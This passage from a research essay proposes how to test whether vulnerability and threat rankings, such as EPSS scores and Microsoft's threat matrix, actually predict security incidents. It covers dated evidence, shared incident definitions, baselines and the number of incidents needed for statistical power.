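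The existing evidence settles neither question. EPSS does not account for an organisation's own controls or estimate impact. When Foundjem and colleagues removed any one type of link from their network, the correlation with CVSS fell by at least 0.09. The links helped reproduce CVSS scores, but the experiment did not measure whether they helped predict incidents.

### Designing a proper test

A proper test would begin with dated rankings from many organisations. Each organisation would rank the same list of threats, record its controls and the evidence for them, and give a copy to an independent body so that nobody could edit it later. Researchers would specify in advance how to break ties and how to measure success, for example by the share of incidents that involved an organisation's top two threats.

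The date of a score matters because scores change as news arrives. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw whose EPSS score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days. CISA added it to the catalogue about seven weeks later. Someone who used only the latest score would overestimate how well EPSS had identified the threat by the end of the first week. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) therefore allows only evidence that was available on the day of each decision. It notes that malware detection research had produced greatly inflated results by ignoring time.

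All the organisations would need the same definition of an incident, including whether blocked attempts and red-team exercises count and how to classify an attack that begins with a stolen password and ends with a poisoned model. Because poisoning may stay hidden for months, they should date each incident from the day it began, and a 30-day period would be too short. To find incidents that nobody noticed, the independent body could inspect a random sample of systems for all the listed threats, not just those ranked first.

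The ranking should then be compared with a simple baseline, such as the likelihood column of Microsoft's matrix, applied unchanged to every organisation, or the order of threats in the previous year's incidents. A detailed ranking that predicts incidents no better than these baselines may still help a team understand its system, but the extra work has not improved its forecasts.

The test would also need many incidents. Suppose each organisation ranks five threats, each incident involves one of them, and a good ranking puts the right threat first 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random ranking. With 10 incidents, a ranking would have to be right at least 5 times to achieve a result that a random ranking would match less than 5% of the time. The good ranking would have only a 37% chance of doing so. With 50 incidents, it would have to be right at least 16 times and would have about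 a 90% chance.

If 2% of organisations had a confirmed incident each year, collecting 50 incidents would take 2,500 organisations one year, or 500 organisations five years. Showing that the ranking beats a sensible baseline, rather than random guessing, would probably take more incidents. The researchers could use the same records to calculate the ranking with and without propagation or controls, so they could test those additions without a separate set of organisations. They would still need enough incidents in the organisations where the versions disagree.
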